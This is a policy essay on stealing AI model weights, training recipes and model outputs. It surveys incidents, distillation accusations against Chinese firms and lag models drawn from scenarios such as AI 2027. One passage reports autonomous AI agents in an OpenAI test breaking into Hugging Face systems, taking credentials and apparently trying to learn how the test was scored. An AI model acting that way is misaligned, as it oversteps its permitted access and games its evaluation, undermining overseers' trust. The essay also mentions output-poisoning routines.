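A thief can't test a recipe that quickly. The thief can check that the code runs and that the documents agree with one another, but can confirm the claimed performance only by training a model. This makes a recipe much more like the stolen plans behind the Soviet bomb. A full test at Olmo's scale costs nearly $3 million and takes eight weeks, and one at frontier scale could use most of the thief's chips.

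Small trials would cost less but could mislead. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method that helps large models greatly may look unimpressive in small ones, and there could even be methods that make small models worse and large ones better. A thief who tested such a method on a small model might discard the most valuable part of the recipe. If a large run did poorly, the thief would also have to work out whether the recipe was incomplete, the developer had planted an error, or the thief's own engineers had made a mistake like the one that gave the chips training SmolLM3 the same random numbers.

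A recipe can also omit information needed to measure the result. DeepSeek's report did not specify how many answers it had sampled from the model for each test, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so that number affects the score. DeepSeek reported a score of 55.5 percent for one of its seven-billion-parameter models, but when Hugging Face tested the same weights, the model scored 50.8. Somebody who had retrained the model from a recipe and got 50.8 might have spent weeks looking for an error in the training.

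Post-training methods are easier to check because the thief can apply them to a model it already has. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that the reinforcement-learning stage of MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model with 456 billion parameters, took three weeks on 512 chips and cost about $530,000. The developer's training logs, if also stolen, might be nearly as useful as the code, because the thief could compare its own run with the original from the first day and stop early if the two diverged.

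### Rivals who already have the skill

How serious these difficulties are depends on the thief. They probably prevent a criminal group or a country with no AI industry from using a frontier recipe at all. China's leading developers, however, already train large models, and *DAPO* shows that one of them could repair an incomplete recipe in weeks. DeepSeek's models were competitive with leading American ones on several tests, even though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the company had used an order of magnitude less compute. Such a rival has most of the absorptive capacity needed to use a stolen recipe.

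Such a rival also has less to learn. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) puts Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models of late 2025 within about 0.2 points of one another, a gap equal to less than five months of progress. A rival this close to the leaders may gain only a few months from a stolen recipe. Whether those months matter depends on what the two sides are racing to do.

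Some of the most valuable ideas can be stated in a sentence. The corrected rule that Gundlach and colleagues credit with a 3.7-fold gain tells developers to increase the size of the model and the amount of data in equal proportion. *DAPO*'s largest improvement came from skipping problems that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. A competent engineer who was told either idea could start work on it the next day. Both are public now, but a developer may have unpublished ideas that are just as short. A short idea can still need enormous compute to be useful. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the rule about model size and data makes little difference to a small training run.

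Know-how that is longer and vaguer than a training recipe may also be getting easier to steal. Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University, told a US congressional commission in April 2026 that companies are restructuring their institutional knowledge so that AI agents can use it. His example was the machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest features on computer chips. Building one is difficult even with stolen designs, and keeping it running takes decades of experience that used to exist only in engineers' heads. Once a company has written that experience down for its agents, a hacker can copy it.

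Lohn gave no figures for how much know-how companies have recorded in this way, and he was speaking about business in general. But AI developers seem likely to be among the first to do so, since they have good reason to use their own agents. Before the SmolLM3 training run, for example, nobody had thought to check the random numbers. Afterwards, an engineer could add that check to an agent's instructions in one sentence, and anyone who stole the instructions would avoid losing a trillion tokens of training to the same bug. Written rules won't cover every fault, and some of the engineers' skill will stay tacit, but a thief doesn't need all of it if the agents that use the instructions can work out some of the rest.

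A thief who steals weights might also get part of the recipe. The thief gets much of the architecture and a model that can write worked solutions for training a new one, as R1 did for Hugging Face. The stolen model's scores also give the thief a target for the new model. But the file doesn't contain the training data, the failed experiments or the settings of the learning algorithm. *DAPO* appeared eight weeks after R1's weights became free to download, and it still had to work out why the published algorithm fell 17 points short.

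## The record of thefts from AI companies

Thieves have stolen from AI developers at almost every stage of making and selling a model. They have copied technical documents, customers' unfinished models, passwords and, on a far larger scale, the answers that models give users. The main exception is the finished weights of a frontier model, since no one has publicly confirmed a theft of them.

### Model weights

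The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. The LLaMA and Miqu weights had leaked before then, but only after their developers gave copies to outsiders.

Thieves may have tried and failed, succeeded without anyone noticing, or not tried very hard. China, at least, may have had little motive until recently because, in Lohn's view, its companies compete to spread cheap models that are good enough for most purposes, while American companies race to build the most capable one. He expects China's motives to grow as leading models become useful for hacking. When he testified in April 2026, Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the public, and he pointed out that China would have to steal it to find out what it could do.

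The Office of Senator Banks (2026) released a letter on 30 April asking AI developers how they vet staff with privileged access and whether they believed they could secure their weights. On 30 September Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights. Data on failed attempts would show whether the lack of confirmed thefts is due to good defences or to a lack of interest. In a Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper noted that few cases of weight theft were known and that the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

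Hackers did reach some weights that autumn, at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October Fireworks discovered that somebody had used its internal credentials without permission. It first reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. On 24 October hackers got in again, this time through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. On 9 November Fireworks revised its account, saying that hackers had reached "secrets [digital keys and passwords], datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of customers, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Press accounts differ on which break-in exposed the models. Investigators blamed the first break-in on a well-known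 criminal group that was after money, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026).

"Incomplete" weights could be those of a model part-way through training, which already runs and can do whatever it has learned so far, or a piece of a weight file, which may not run at all. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes the weights as unfinished, which suggests a partly trained model. The thieves may have gained little in either case. Notion, one of the affected customers, used Fireworks partly to run open-weight models. If the stolen models were customised versions of public ones, the thieves gained only the customisation.

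The credentials caused more trouble. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to some of its stored data. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that after Fireworks exposed the key, the attacker copied recordings of coding agents at work, found passwords in a few of them, and used those to get into Cursor's other tools. On 29 October the attacker put a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's online marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours and reached up to 5,000 users. None of these reports describes any use of the unfinished models. The recordings may also have been useful to a rival with a base model, which could train on them because they show how agents worked through programming tasks.

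Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a system of autonomous AI agents broke into part of the company's infrastructure in July and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI concluded in August that its own agents had probably done this during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. Because nobody was trying to build a product, the case doesn't show what a rival would want, but it is evidence about Hugging Face's defences and OpenAI's controls.

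### Chip designs, code and know-how

In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to PixelMind AI, a news site, prosecutors showed that he had taken more than 2,000 pages of Google's AI secrets in 2022 and 2023. The indictment described the pages as covering the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs its models.

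Of all the recorded thefts from AI companies, Ding's theft from Google is the most like the theft of blueprints, because a chip design is useless without a factory. The software that gets thousands of chips to work together would be easier to use, but only for someone who had thousands of chips, and it would need changes to run on chips other than Google's. The verdict established that Ding took the files and meant to benefit a foreign government, but not how much the files would have helped, because American law doesn't require prosecutors to show that anyone built anything from them.

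In another case, xAI, the company behind the Grok models, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI. The claims are still unproven, and a civil suit requires less proof than a criminal case. But the suit involves a situation that is rare in the history of weapons. When engineers move between two leading AI developers, the new employer already has the chips, the staff and much of the same software, so it could use a stolen method with very little preparation.

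Know-how can also leave a company without anyone stealing files. Lohn told the commission that China had used generous offers and coercion to bring AI researchers home. Recruiting researchers is usually legal, so court records would not show how much of China's progress came this way.

The source code of Anthropic's Claude Code leaked at the end of March 2026. The code is scaffolding, and similar coding tools were already public, but readers could learn from it immediately. Lohn thought Chinese developers would have noticed one routine in particular, which Anthropic was using to poison models that try to copy its product. A company collecting Claude's answers would have learned from that routine what to look for.

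### Access to somebody else's model

Thieves can also steal a customer's access to a model without taking the weights. A customer's software usually identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password, and the provider bills the owner of the key. Criminals who steal these keys run models at the owner's expense, a practice that security researchers call LLMjacking. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports bills of more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million before the victims cut off the thieves.

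Some groups break in and others resell the access. One illicit service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of leading models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. One of Jet Night's suppliers of stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Fireworks says its breaches were part of this wave of attacks.

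A stolen key is even easier to use than stolen weights, because the provider supplies the chips and inference software, and the thief doesn't need to know the model's architecture. Keys are also quick to test, as the KGB found with John Walker's cipher lists. One group tested keys it had found in public code by sending requests too small to set off the victims' alarms. But the owner can cancel a key as soon as somebody notices the theft. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims revoked the keys it was using. The model also stays on the provider's machines, so its safeguards remain in place and the provider can see the thief's requests.

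### Distillation as a way of copying

Jet Night's customers want a model's answers for their own use. Other companies collect answers to train their own models, and American developers and officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this on an enormous scale. Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the House committee on China that the copier opens accounts under false pretences, sends the model many questions, and trains its own model on the answers.

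A model's answers are finished examples of what it can do, so a copier can train another model on them without knowing how the developer built the original. Unlike a design, they don't explain how the developer built it, and they don't run as a working artefact would. But if an answer sets out a good way to solve a problem, the student model can learn from it to solve similar problems.

The copier needs a base model to train on the answers. It can download one, but the base model limits what the student can learn, so the best results require a strong base. The copier also needs staff who can choose useful questions, throw out bad answers and check that the student is improving rather than just imitating the teacher's style.

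Training on copied answers may need little compute. Apertus, a Swiss model, took six million chip-hours to train on 15 trillion tokens. At that rate, one pass over 10 billion tokens of copied answers would take about 4,000 chip-hours, or $8,000 at $2 an hour. Several passes, failed trials and later reinforcement learning would multiply that cost many times, but the total would still be small next to the cost of the base model.

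In a letter reported by Defense One (2026), a group of experts urged the United States to keep advanced chips from China, arguing that China could not effectively replicate the capabilities it distils without them. Their argument is weak for the copying itself, which takes relatively little computing power, but stronger for the work around it. A company needs large clusters to pre-train a strong base model, to improve the student model by reinforcement learning, and to serve the finished model to millions of people. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, told a hearing of the House committee on China that leading AI researchers consistently gave him two reasons for China's fast progress, distillation and access to American chips.

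Like the Soviet physicists with the bomb papers, copiers can't simply trust what they take, because a developer can tamper with it. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that three American agencies recommended such tampering in a September 2026 advisory. A provider could limit how deeply the model reasons for a suspected copier, vary the style of its answers, or switch the copier to a weaker model without saying so. The agencies say that the Chinese companies have built systems to check the quality of the answers and detect these tricks. Unlike the physicists, a company can also test the answers inexpensively by training a small model on a sample of them.

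Distillation works only on models that a developer lets outsiders use, so it would not have worked on Mythos while Anthropic was withholding it. Restricting the strongest models to a few trusted customers will make distillation harder, but it will also give anyone determined to have those models more reason to try to steal the weights.

### Accusations against Chinese companies

American developers had complained about distillation for a year before they began to publish figures. In April 2025 the House committee on China said that DeepSeek's staff had infiltrated American models and broken the companies' terms of service, according to The Washington Times (2025). In February 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all made new accusations, according to Just Security and Fox News. In September *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against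 U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six companies.

| Accuser and date | Accused | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2026 | Private companies and state-aligned actors | Campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts to copy Gemini's reasoning |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Staff developed ways around access restrictions and harvested outputs |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
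| Anthropic, later in 2026 | Alibaba | About 28.8 million queries |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | Billions of tokens in millions of requests since at least late 2024 |

Anthropic's February figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer could reach in a few months. The provider therefore has to notice that many accounts are behaving alike. The agencies list signs such as nonstop use and new subscriptions that hit their limits almost immediately. They also describe grey-market resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from, and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. These details make it unlikely that ordinary customer use explains the whole pattern.

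China rejects the accusations. An embassy spokesman called the House committee's 2025 findings "groundless". According to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, the embassy said after the advisory that the United States was attacking China's AI industry by hyping distillation, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman credited the country's progress to self-reliance and scientific strength. These replies don't address the specific accounts and requests that the Americans describe.

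Whether distillation is theft is unsettled. It breaks the developers' terms of use, but Lohn told the commission that it was unclear whether American law on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibits it. Senators had introduced a bill on the subject two weeks earlier. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that distillation was one kind of misuse among many, and that companies have to weigh preventing misuse against giving their customers easy access.

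### How much distillation helps

The agencies say distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it, and that it greatly shortens development and lowers its cost. This is a much stronger claim than that copying took place. CNN quotes them as reasoning that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns indicate the campaigns' importance.

That inference is weak, because a company might collect billions of tokens simply because they are cheap, then find that most add little to what its own methods produce. A small volume would not prove that the effect was small, either. Ten billion tokens is less than a thousandth of what Apertus was trained on, but developers have made highly capable models by distilling as few as 1,000 examples. The value of copied answers depends on which ones the copier chose and what its model could already do.

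Public experiments partly answer this question. Hugging Face trained a small model on 350,000 of R1's worked solutions and came close to matching DeepSeek's own small model, so distillation works. Anthropic's February count of exchanges was about 46 times as large. *DAPO* reports improving a model through reinforcement learning with no teacher model, which is evidence that developers can make progress without distillation. But the work started from Alibaba's Qwen, and Alibaba is one of the accused companies, so it doesn't show what a Chinese developer could do with no American outputs anywhere in its model's training history.

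A proper estimate would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the American models' answers and one without. Outsiders can make this comparison with open models. For DeepSeek's or Moonshot's leading models, only those companies have the training data, and they have no reason to publish the result.

The dispute over DeepSeek's costs has the same difficulty. The agencies object that the company's reported $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of the data it got by distillation. The figure also excludes everything spent before the final training run. The bill in the Jet Night case worked out at just under $2 a call, and at that price 16 million exchanges would cost roughly $30 million. Most questions in a distillation campaign are probably much cheaper, and the agencies say that the companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them. A copier's accounts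 also leave out what others spent on the research that made the answers good.

In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made a more careful claim. He accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns (AP, 2026). But Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he said these campaigns let them release models that *appear* to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. A student model trained on answers to common kinds of question may do well on tests that contain such questions and worse on unfamiliar work. If so, test scores would overstate how much a copier had gained.

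A company that relied on distillation alone would have to collect new answers whenever a better model came out, much as Walker had to keep stealing keys. But nobody can take back what the company has already learned, so blocking the 24,000 accounts would have had no effect on any model already trained on answers collected through them.

### Incidents that never become public

In 2023, a private individual hacked into an internal forum for OpenAI's employees and gained access to company secrets. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, which found out from *The New York Times* the following year, as GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* recounts. Since OpenAI didn't disclose this break-in publicly, there may be others that outsiders don't know about.

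Companies also have more reason to disclose distillation than weight theft. A developer that complains of distillation presents itself as the victim of a foreign rival and implies that its product was worth copying. Announcing the theft of its weights would mean admitting that its security had failed, and might frighten customers and investors. The public record would therefore contain more reports of distillation than of weight theft even if both were common.

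Prosecutions also bias the record toward thieves whom American courts can try. Ding worked in the United States, for a company with records of what he had copied. Those courts can seldom try hackers who work for a foreign government. The convictions are therefore better evidence about dishonest employees than about foreign intelligence services, which worry officials most.

First reports can also be wrong. Fireworks said at first that it had found no sign of access to customers' models, then confirmed about a month later that there had been access. The company had hired outside investigators, and a developer that investigated less thoroughly might never have corrected its first statement.

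The large numbers in the distillation dispute come from the accusers. Anthropic decided which accounts were fraudulent and which belonged to the same campaign, and outsiders can't repeat the count without its logs. A copier also may not have trained on every exchange it collected. The government's support adds some weight, since intelligence agencies have sources that companies lack, but the sources overlap. In November 2026, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report drew on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories. Treating the companies, agencies and committees as independent sources may therefore mean counting some of the same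 evidence several times.

The lack of weight thefts in the record is therefore hard to interpret. Google's security researchers reported in September 2026 that hackers were increasingly targeting AI companies' models and source code, which does not show that any were stolen. Mahmood told the House committee on China that the United States could not protect its model weights if the Chinese government decided to steal them. He may be right, but a successful theft might leave no public sign. A government could run the model on its own servers, for its own hackers or analysts, and release nothing that anyone could compare with the original. The only evidence might then be in the developer's logs.

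## Models and scenarios: what a theft would change

No theft of frontier weights has been confirmed, so analysts have to estimate what one would change by comparing two imagined futures, one with the theft and one without. Glitz and Meyersson could estimate the effect of East Germany's spying because they had two decades of data on what the spies delivered and on productivity. For AI, analysts can measure how far the likely thief trails the leader and how fast the leader is advancing, but they have to assume the rest.

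The main quantity in these comparisons is the lag, the number of months since the leader first had a model as good as the thief's best. A theft helps the thief for as long as the lag is shorter than it would have been without the theft.

### How far behind the thief starts

Lohn said, without citing a measurement, that Chinese models had tended to trail the American leaders by about half a year. Epoch AI has measured the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on dozens of tests into one scale. On that index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

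Without the theft, a thief that can't train models would download free ones, so it would be as far behind the leading model as open-weight models are. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated this gap at four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. They repeatedly recalculated the comparison from random resamplings of the test scores, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of them. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average gap rose to six months.

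Both figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more closely to the public ones, and companies sometimes withhold their strongest models. According to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, and about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September.

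Six months is therefore a reasonable starting point for a thief, though it may be too short for one who can access an unreleased model.

### Month by month after a theft

Suppose the leader makes one month of progress every month and the thief follows six months behind. In month 0 the thief steals the leader's best weights, gets them running at once, and never steals again. After *t* months its lag is

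lag = min(*t*, 6)

The stolen model falls one month further behind each month. By month six the thief's own models are as good as the stolen one, so the theft no longer helps.

Suppose the thief instead steals the recipe from the earlier example, which needs a third as much compute as the thief's own methods and saves about four months of lag. If the thief's own methods improve sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, they would match the recipe in about seven months (log 3 ÷ log 6 = 0.61 years). The thief must also train a model before it gains anything. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses three months as an illustrative length for a training run.

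The table shows the thief's lag in months. In the third column, the thief uses the recipe unchanged, and the saving shrinks from four months to nothing as its own methods catch up with it. In the last column, its researchers improve the recipe as fast as they would have improved their old methods, so the saving lasts.

| Months since theft | Stolen weights | Stolen recipe, unchanged | Stolen recipe, improved |
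|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.1 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 4.3 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 4.9 | 2 |
| 9 | 6 | 5.4 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 11 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

A thief gains more from the weights for the first three months and more from the recipe after that. How long the recipe stays valuable depends on whether the thief's researchers can build on it, which is an assumption in both columns.

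There is some evidence that followers improve largely by working out what leaders have done. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies had reasoning models within months of o1, OpenAI's first. A thief that normally learns this way would get the leader's methods early, but would then have little new to copy until public knowledge passed those methods, as in the third column. A thief with original ideas could add them to the stolen methods. DeepSeek invented the training method GRPO, so a leading Chinese developer would probably fall between the two columns.

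RAND warned in its study of algorithmic insights that stealing them could "compress years of AI progress". A country that is years behind could gain that much, but a rival only six months behind would have to overtake the leader to gain more than six months.

Repeated thefts would make a large difference. A thief that stole new weights every three months would never be more than three months behind, even if its own work was poor.

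### Thieves with more or less compute

The thief in this example is six months behind the leader and has just under 60 percent of the leader's compute. Based on figures from Ho and colleagues, the compute shortage accounts for two months of that lag, and the thief's worse methods account for the other four. A thief with less compute would start further behind.

One way to compare thefts is to add up the reduction in lag over time, counting a lag that is one month shorter for one month as one lag-month. For a thief *D* months behind, stolen weights save *D* months at first, and the saving falls steadily to zero over *D* months, for a total of *D*²/2 lag-months. The unchanged recipe saves 4 × 7 ÷ 2 = 14 lag-months. The last column of the next table again assumes, arbitrarily, that the recipe's gain fades at small scale.

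| Thief's training compute, as a share of the leader's | Lag before theft (months) | Lag-months saved by weights | Lag-months saved by recipe | Lag-months saved by recipe, if the gain fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| About 60% | 6 | 18 | 14 | 12 |
| A third | 8 | 32 | 14 | 11 |
| A tenth | 12 | 72 | 14 | 7 |
| None, so it uses free models | 4 to 7 | 8 to 25 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the thief's lag quadruples the value of stolen weights, because the thief makes a bigger jump and keeps the benefit for longer. Unless the thief can improve the recipe, it is worth more than the weights only if the thief has as much compute as the leader. These totals compare the quality of the thief's best model and leave out how many copies the thief can run, which would also be limited for a thief with few chips.

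A stolen recipe may help Chinese companies even less. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. As in the earlier example, training with a tenth of the leader's compute would by itself put a company about eight months behind. The average Chinese lag is seven months, so the difference in compute would be enough to account for all of it, even if Chinese methods were no worse. If Chinese methods are already as good as American ones, a stolen recipe would save almost no time.

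This calculation is only suggestive. The effect of compute on capability is uncertain, and the best Chinese models may come from companies with larger budgets than those two. Distillation could also be hiding a real gap in methods. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten.

### Shelf life

If the top-ranked model were stolen, another model would soon overtake it. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models in turn held the highest score on the Capabilities Index, and Epoch AI found that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had led for 352 days. Some models took the lead by tiny margins, and counting only statistically significant changes would lengthen several of the leads.

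But a thief doesn't need the best model to benefit, only a better one than it could otherwise have. The thief in the example keeps that advantage for six months. A user with a particular job in mind keeps it until a free model can do the job. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that newer open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks for which companies pay Anthropic. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had also turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. A hacker who wanted only that ability would by then have had no reason to steal a closed model.

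An aircraft design can keep its value for decades. In the Gillis' example, China's most advanced fighter engine was still failing tests in 2019 after some three decades of work. A complete design for a working engine, stolen in 1989, would still have been ahead of China's own work 30 years later. Even if China had needed ten years to learn to build it, it would have had 20 years to benefit. But if an AI developer took seven months to get the stolen recipe working, its own methods would have caught up by then.

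A lack of tacit knowledge can therefore stop someone who steals aircraft blueprints from building anything, while it may delay an AI developer by only a few months. But that delay can take up most of the time in which the stolen recipe is useful.

### If the stolen model can do research

A stolen model that could do AI research would speed up the thief's own work, so it would remain valuable past the point when the thief's models would have caught up without the theft.

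Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, describe this effect with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI, including the time it spends on experiments. They attribute about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to extra compute, which the multiplier leaves unchanged. The overall pace is therefore

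pace = 0.5 + 0.5 × multiplier

With a multiplier of 1.5, the leader makes 1.25 months of ordinary progress each month. A rival without such a model makes one, so a six-month lag grows to nine months over a year. If the rival steals the model and gets the same multiplier, the lag stays at six months. With a multiplier of 3, the rival's lag after a year would be 18 months without the theft and six with it. The theft therefore reduces the lag by three months in the first case and 12 in the second, and the reduction is still growing at the end of the year.

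The rival gains less from a theft if it already has a fairly good model. If a free model gives it a multiplier of 1.3, for example, stealing one with a multiplier of 1.5 adds only a tenth of a month of progress per month. The leader also soon has a better model to do its research, while the thief has only the stolen one until it steals again or trains its own.

Such a model could also do the work of the skilled staff that a stolen recipe needs. A thief could ask it to adapt the training code to different chips, monitor the early readings of a run and look for the causes of faults. In the scenario, an AI called Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments. It is weaker at deciding which experiments are worth doing, matching only a scientist at the 25th percentile of its developer's staff. A stolen recipe contains the results of many such decisions,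 so the two thefts would complement each other. By copying the weights, the thief could also gain much of the absorptive capacity that a firm normally has to build itself.

If a thief used copies of a stolen model as researchers, the copies would still compete with experiments for the thief's chips. Epoch AI finds that AI companies already use most of their compute for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more for experiments than for final training runs.

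How much AI speeds up research today is therefore an important input. Lohn told the commission in April 2026 that American companies were racing to build AI that could recursively improve itself, which describes their goal, not what they have achieved. That same month, Epoch AI called the speed-up "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though it expected this to change within a few years.

For the process to sustain itself, each model would have to speed up research enough to produce a further speed-up, without extra human effort to compensate as new ideas get harder to find. A company whose models had reached that point should increase its lead over the others. Public scores up to June 2026 showed little sign of this. No model since GPT-4 had led for as long as 100 days, and Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the best models had risen only from three months to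 four. This evidence is weak, because a company could keep its best research model private and the scores would not reflect it.

### Weight theft in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the leading American AI company is the fictional OpenBrain. China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, and its best company trails OpenBrain by about six months. Chinese spies constantly steal OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets, yet the gap does not close. The scenario evidently assumes that stolen methods cannot make up for having so few chips, which fits the calculation above.

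In the scenario, by early 2026 China could do its research almost 50 percent faster if it stole the weights of Agent-1, the model OpenBrain uses for its own research. Chinese intelligence agencies believe they can take the multi-terabyte file from OpenBrain's servers, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. They must decide whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model and risk being shut out.

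In the simple month-by-month model, the thief has no reason to wait, because a theft saves the same amount whenever it happens. Waiting makes sense if later AI models speed up research more. Agent-1 eventually doubles OpenBrain's pace of algorithmic progress, and Agent-2 triples it.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, has China steal Agent-2 in early 2027. The American government finds out within a month and helps OpenBrain strengthen its defences, but reaching a level that should stop the most capable states takes about a year. The theft greatly reduces China's lag, but the stolen copy starts to go out of date the next day because OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights daily.

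Dean considers algorithmic secrets much harder to guard than weights. He assumes a thief needs to take about one kilobyte of the most important information a month, compared with two terabytes for the weights. He calls this about a million times less data, although his own figures give a factor of two billion. Around 1,000 employees have broad access to the secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. If he is right, a rival is already getting some of the secrets, and stealing more of them would add less than the tables suggest.

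Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and Dean polled security professionals at workshops. This work makes the scenario better informed, but the writers still had to estimate the size of the multiplier and the success of the theft themselves. They think AI could plausibly go from assisting research to surpassing people at every task up to five times faster or slower than in the scenario. At a fifth of the speed, a single stolen model would have far less effect on the outcome. The theft is set in early 2027, so it can't yet be compared with real events.

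### Theft as an argument against racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the possibility of theft to argue against an American race to build superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They take two assumptions from those who favour the race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that states are rational, put survival first and understand what is at stake. Katzke and Futerman want to show that anyone who accepts both assumptions should oppose the race, but they do not argue for the assumptions themselves.

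If both assumptions hold, China and Russia could not ignore an American project. If they could steal its research or weights, they might keep pace at little cost, because the United States would have paid for the work. Otherwise, they might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Tighter security would make an attack more likely, and might also drive away researchers and concentrate the project at one site that a single strike could destroy.

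Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. Each gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual way, swaps these last two payoffs, but their text makes the intended order clear.) If a state thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will hold back, it does better by holding back too when

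10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is more than one in nine. Theft strengthens the case for restraint. If the side that held back could steal its way level, a race by one side would end like a race by both, with 1 for each. Holding back would then be the better choice whenever there was any chance that the rival would do the same.

That result holds only if theft closes the gap completely, but Katzke and Futerman give no figures for how much of a lead it would remove. In the month-by-month model, a single theft of weights brings the thief level only at the start and provides no chips.

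Their first assumption also makes theft a less reliable way for rivals to catch up. They argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities improved extremely fast, because otherwise rivals would have time to respond. But when progress is that fast, a model stolen three months before the breakthrough may be nearly useless, and a thief who waits for the finished system may steal it only after the leader has used it. Theft therefore removes a lead most reliably when progress is slow and the lead is not decisive.

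The claim that a state must choose between being robbed and being attacked also leaves out partial theft. A rival that stole enough to stay only a few months behind might feel safe enough not to attack, while the leader kept some of its advantage. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a rival might not attack if it thought it could win the race, but they say the race would have to be dangerously close, with no time for safety work.

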